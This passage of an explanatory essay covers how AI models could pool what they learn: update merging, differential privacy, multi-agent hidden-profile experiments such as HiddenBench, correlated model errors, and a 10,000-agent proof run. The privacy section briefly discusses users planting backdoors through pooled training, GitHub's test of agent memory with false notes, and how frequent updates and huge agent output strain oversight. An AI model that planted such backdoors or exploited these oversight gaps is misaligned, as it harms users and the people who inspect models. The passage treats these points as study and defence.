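Adding the changes instead would preserve the full 0.5, but it would also add everything else the versions had learned. If their updates are perpendicular and equally long, as those of DiLoCo copies roughly are, the sum of 1,000 updates is about 32 (√1,000) times as long as each one. The merged model would then be much further from its starting point than any customer's version, and merging tends to fail when models have moved far apart.

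Developers could merge versions more often so that they stay similar, or merge only versions that do related jobs. Cohere made merging work partly by training its specialist models on one another's subjects, but a company can't train a hospital's model on a law firm's files. Training one model on records from all the customers, as Cursor does, avoids the problem if the customers agree to share their records.

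Patel expects models that learn from different experience to become more varied than today's few, similar ones. A drawback of frequent merging is that it would make them more alike again.

### Privacy, poisoned data and the cost of many versions

Strong privacy protection limits what one person can pass on. Google's method, *differential privacy*, caps the size of each phone's contribution and adds random noise, so that the finished model would be almost the same if any one phone had not taken part. In the models that Xu and colleagues describe, the noise was typically seven times the cap. The model still learns a phrase that millions of people type, but it should not learn a fact that only one person knows. Small groups get weaker protection because each phone must take part more often. Portugal's model used about 0.8 million phones and had a privacy loss four times as high as Brazil's,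 which used 16.6 million.

The usual way to protect notes is to keep them in one place. GitHub keeps its notes about a project only in that project's repository. According to GitHub's documentation, its agents use a person's saved preferences only when working for that person, although administrators on business and enterprise plans can view and delete those preferences. So a lesson from one company doesn't reach another. Patel expects AI developers to push customers to share more, by subsidising those who allow training on their sessions or by withholding the best models from those who refuse.

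Pooling also gives an attacker a way to affect every user. Patel asks how a developer that combines lessons from many users could stop a user from planting a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. GitHub tested its agents' memory by adding false notes that contradicted the code or cited lines that didn't exist, and the agents caught and corrected them every time. Such notes are easy to check against the code, but a false claim about what a customer prefers would be harder to catch. A false claim already trained into the weights could not simply be deleted.

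Daily updates would complicate oversight too. Patel points out that many proposals for regulating AI rely on inspectors being able to test a finished model before release. He suggests that monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense for a model that keeps changing. More than a hundred versions would still come out between monthly inspections at Cursor's rate of one every five hours.

Finally, separate versions are expensive to run. To write each token, a GPU has to load weights from memory, and it can use the same weights for many conversations at once. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 conversations in progress to run efficiently, and that one person using a private version alone might need over 100 times as much computing per token. A large company could have enough conversations to run its own version efficiently, but an individual could not.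 Storing a million private copies of a trillion-weight model would also take two million terabytes.

Small adapters would avoid much of this cost, because many users could share one set of main weights. But Patel's estimate assumes that an adapter can't hold everything a model learns in a year on the job.

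## Studies of human teams and teams of AI agents

In experiments, people and AI agents both often fail to share facts their teammates lack, even when those facts would fit into a few sentences. Once each AI agent states everything it knows, the agents do almost as well as a single agent that has all the facts. Any further gain has to come from doing more work or dividing it better, because the agents have no more facts to share.

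### Facts that only one person holds

Psychologists study this with *hidden profiles*, decisions in which the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives a simple case. Three judges choose between candidates A and B. All three know A's weaknesses and B's strengths, but each knows a different pair of A's strengths and a different pair of B's weaknesses.

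| | A's strengths | A's weaknesses | B's strengths | B's weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each judge knows | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| What the three know together | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Each judge prefers B, although A is clearly better. They can find this out only by combining what they know.

The method goes back to *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), in which groups of four students picked the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two had four of each. In some groups, every member read every point. In the rest, each member read all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of the good ones. The students handed back the descriptions before the discussion, and Stasser and Titus warned them that other members might have information they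 lacked.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose the best candidate, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Talking didn't help the divided groups, since the share of members who preferred the best candidate fell slightly, from 23% beforehand to 19% afterward. The seven divided groups that chose correctly all included at least two members who had favoured the best candidate from the start.

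In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than fully informed groups, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. If this is a ratio of odds, as is common in such analyses, about a third of groups with divided information would solve a task that 80% of fully informed groups solve. Motivation doesn't explain the failures. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which people were paid for good decisions and all members of a group were given the same preferences, yet most groups still chose the worse option.

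### Why groups dwell on what everyone knows

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Stasser and Titus point out that a fact comes up if at least one person who knows it remembers and mentions it. If each person mentions any fact they know with probability *p*, a fact known to *n* people comes up with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is 30%. In a group of four, a fact that everyone knows comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one person knows comes up 30% of the time. The students would then mention about three of the best candidate's four bad points but only two or three of the eight good ones, so they would tend to hear more bad points than good, even if nobody argued unfairly. In a group of ten, a fact that everyone knows would come up 97% of the time, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that larger groups spend a greater proportion of the discussion on shared information.

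People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. After the discussion, Stasser and Titus's students remembered more good points about the winning candidate than they had before it, although most members of the divided groups had read those points at the start.

People may make the wrong choice even after all the facts are shared. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave each person part of the information, then a written record of a discussion that covered every fact. People still hardly ever solved hidden profiles, which suggests that a first impression affects how they judge later facts.

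An AI system can help people share what they know without knowing any of the facts itself. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three people choose a job candidate by text chat. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against an early consensus. It wrote either to the whole group or privately to each member. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with a facilitator and 32.6% of those without one.

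Groups without a facilitator mentioned, on average, only 1.7 of the six facts about the best candidate that a single member held. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, an increase that could be due to chance, yet they chose correctly as often as groups with a shared facilitator. The facilitator also made unanimous votes much more likely. A group's choice counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, so some of the improvement may reflect more agreement rather than better pooling of information.

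### Knowing whom to ask

A team doesn't have to copy all its knowledge into every member. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner described *transactive memory*, in which the members of a couple or team remember different things and also remember who knows what. If one partner handles the taxes and the other handles the car, each only needs to know when to ask the other.

In 1995, Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote tested whether groups work better when their members train together. They taught students to assemble radios, some alongside the people they would later work with and others alone. When the groups built a radio a week later, those who had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes. Better communication could have explained this, so Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky (2000) trained people separately and gave them written information about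 one another's skills. These groups did about as well as groups that had trained together, so knowing who was good at what was apparently enough to produce the benefit.

When team members know who has which skill, a very short message can be useful. "Ask Maria about soldering" contains a few dozen bits and takes two seconds to say, while learning to solder as well as Maria might take months. But the team can use her skill only as fast as she can work or explain, and it loses the skill if she leaves. Hinton's thousand students could also cover a thousand courses if each took one and they all knew whom to ask. They would have trouble with a problem that needed ideas from twenty courses, because twenty people would have to talk it through.

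### The same test with AI agents

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents act as village leaders choosing an evacuation route. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so the bridge to West City and the tunnel to East Town look safer. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the road to North Hill.

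The researchers tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, mostly in groups of four copies. When the facts were divided among the agents, they chose correctly after discussion 30.1% of the time on average. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone with all the facts. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups, and discussion did not help GPT-5-Nano.

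GPT-4.1 scored 51% in groups of three, 32% in groups of four, 18% in groups of five, 28% in groups of six and 2% in groups of seven. This is weak evidence that larger groups do worse, because each size had different tasks and the sizes above four had only five tasks each.

To find out where groups go wrong, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in 18 of the tasks.

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
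|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and a doubt about the leading option, then sums up and votes | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent states everything it knows in its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could clearly combine the facts once they had them. They mostly failed because they did not mention them.

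The scores for ordinary discussion look too low. Li and colleagues' results by group size imply that GPT-4.1 averaged about 34% over all 65 tasks, and a random subset of them would rarely average as low as 3.7%. The improvement over ordinary discussion may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table, but this doesn't affect the high scores in the last row.

The instructions may also have caused some of the silence. They told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences and did not mention that others had different information, which Stasser and Titus had told their students. On three of the tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% with the usual instructions, 36.7% when told that the agents' information differed, and 46.7% when told to share everything. A single agent with all the facts scored 73.3%, so better instructions closed only about half of the gap. Longer discussions did not close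 it either, as the score peaked at 15 rounds and fell to 13.3% at 20.

Adding a dissenter helped some models and hurt others. Telling one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the rest raised the group's score from 23.3% to 49.2%, but the same instruction lowered the score of the Gemini-2.5-Flash group from 88.9% to 30.6%.

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, tested a more flexible approach on 12 models. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is. A controller then decides whether the group needs a challenge, a clarification or new evidence, and who should speak. If the group needs new evidence, the controller calls on the agent that has spoken least, since that agent is most likely to have something left to say. This rule is a crude substitute for transactive memory, because the controller has to guess who knows what. The approach made groups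 more accurate than fixed turns or free discussion.

### People and agents on the same tasks

Li and colleagues also gave three of their tasks to 24 groups of four people, who had 15 minutes to discuss each choice by text chat. The table shows the percentage of members who chose the right option.

| | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts divided, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Facts divided, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
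| All members have all the facts | 60.4% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at using a full set of facts, but worse at pooling facts that were divided among team members. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between divided and full information for people and 31% for GPT-4.1.

The experiment mainly shows that results depend heavily on the model. Without a dissenter, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 88.9%, more than twice the human score, apparently on the same three tasks. GPT-5-Mini scored zero in the same test. With only three tasks and models from 2025, the experiment doesn't show that people pool facts better than AI agents in general. The people were also strangers recruited online, so they had no transactive memory to draw on.

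None of these groups could share weights or activations. An agent that sent its KV cache would pass on its private facts without having to decide which ones mattered, and this might avoid the main cause of failure in HiddenBench. But telling agents to state everything they know has much the same effect using only text, at least when their private facts are as short as these.

### More knowledge or more work

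A team of agents can beat a single agent because its members know different things or because they do more computing. Researchers can separate these two explanations by giving the single agent all the team's facts and the same amount of computing.

In some of Babu and colleagues' tests, groups with divided facts did better than groups in which every agent had all the facts. Pooling can't explain this, since the fully informed agents already had every fact. The controller's extra computing may have helped, because it tries out each possible step before choosing one, generating a message and updating every agent's estimates each time. Better-directed discussion may also have helped the agents reason about facts they already had.

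The same is true of several strong results for teams of identical agents. *Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams passing KV caches improved average accuracy by 12.0 to 16.5% over a single agent, with 1.3 to 1.6 times its computing overhead. The agents started with the same question and the same weights. They gained by planning, checking and voting on one another's work rather than by pooling separate knowledge.

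According to Zhang and Emu, Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025) found that teams of AI agents often made only minimal gains over single agents. The study examined more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work and sorted what went wrong into 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three broad categories: poor system design, poor checking of results, and failures between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring what another agent said. The list doesn't show whether a single agent would have avoided these failures.

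*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a Google-led study by Yubin Kim and colleagues from December 2025, compared single agents with four kinds of team more directly. It tested 180 combinations of model, team and task, with the same tools and a matched budget of tokens. On financial analysis, teams with a central coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which every step depends on the one before, all four kinds of team scored 39 to 70% lower than a single agent.

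Because the budgets were equal, the gain in finance didn't come from extra tokens. It probably came from dividing the work. One agent could study a company's costs while another studied its competitors, and each could then share what the others hadn't read. The planning task had little to divide, and the agents used part of their budget on messages. Teams also tended to help little or not at all once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task. The models date from 2025, so that threshold may have changed.

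### Why identical copies may have little to pool

Copies of one model start with the same knowledge because they were trained on the same data. They differ in what they have read since, in their instructions and in the random sampling used to generate their text.

Suppose three agents each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and they vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than a single agent.

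Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If *n* agents make numerical estimates of equal quality, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, their average is as good as the average of this many independent agents:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between agents (ρ) is 0.5, three agents are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and 10,000 are equivalent to just under two. The equivalent number of independent agents can't exceed 1/ρ, however many agents take part.

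Even different models make many of the same errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even across companies. The 60% is a rate of agreement rather than a correlation, so it can't be used as ρ in the formula. Copies of a single model would presumably agree even more often.

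Zhang and Emu cite work from 2026 showing that agents who have talked to one another may agree because they influenced one another, so counting their votes can overstate the evidence.

Correlated errors may also help explain why people pooled facts better than GPT-4.1. Before discussion, one person in eight chose the right option, compared with fewer than one in a hundred GPT-4.1 agents. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, the divided groups that succeeded all had members who favoured the best candidate from the start. A group of identical copies is much less likely to include such a member by chance.

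### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest documented case of AI agents working together is the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest under a smooth force can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents found the proof in about 88 hours. All the agents ran an internal model, and the group that succeeded had about 10,000 working at once.

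The account describes several ways in which results spread:

- Agents could send messages to others in their own group.
- OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, collected the most useful insights from each group, and OpenAI used them in new instructions for the groups. The group that found the proof received such guidance.
- Nearly 100 agents had first solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.
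- When a further trained version of the model became available, OpenAI moved the agents to it.

OpenAI has not published further details of the exchange method, such as the format of the messages, who received them, how agents decided what to share or how Codex chose the best insights. It also doesn't say whether the new version of the model had learned anything from the agents' work. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention any exchange of weight updates or activations between agents.

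The agents sent few messages relative to how much they wrote. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have sent about three messages an hour. At four bits a token, all their writing amounts to about 5 × 10¹¹ bits, a thirtieth of the size of one full update to a trillion-weight model.

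The run doesn't show how much sharing helped, because OpenAI reports no comparison with agents that worked alone using the same number of tokens. When a computer can check the answers, as one did here, making many attempts can succeed without sharing. If each of 10,000 agents had one chance in 10,000 of finding a proof alone, and their attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 63% of the time. OpenAI told different groups to try different approaches, which would have made their attempts less alike and given the groups more to tell one another.

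OpenAI says it monitored the agents throughout. If all their output was ordinary text, a person reading without a break at Brysbaert's average speed would need more than 800 years to finish it.
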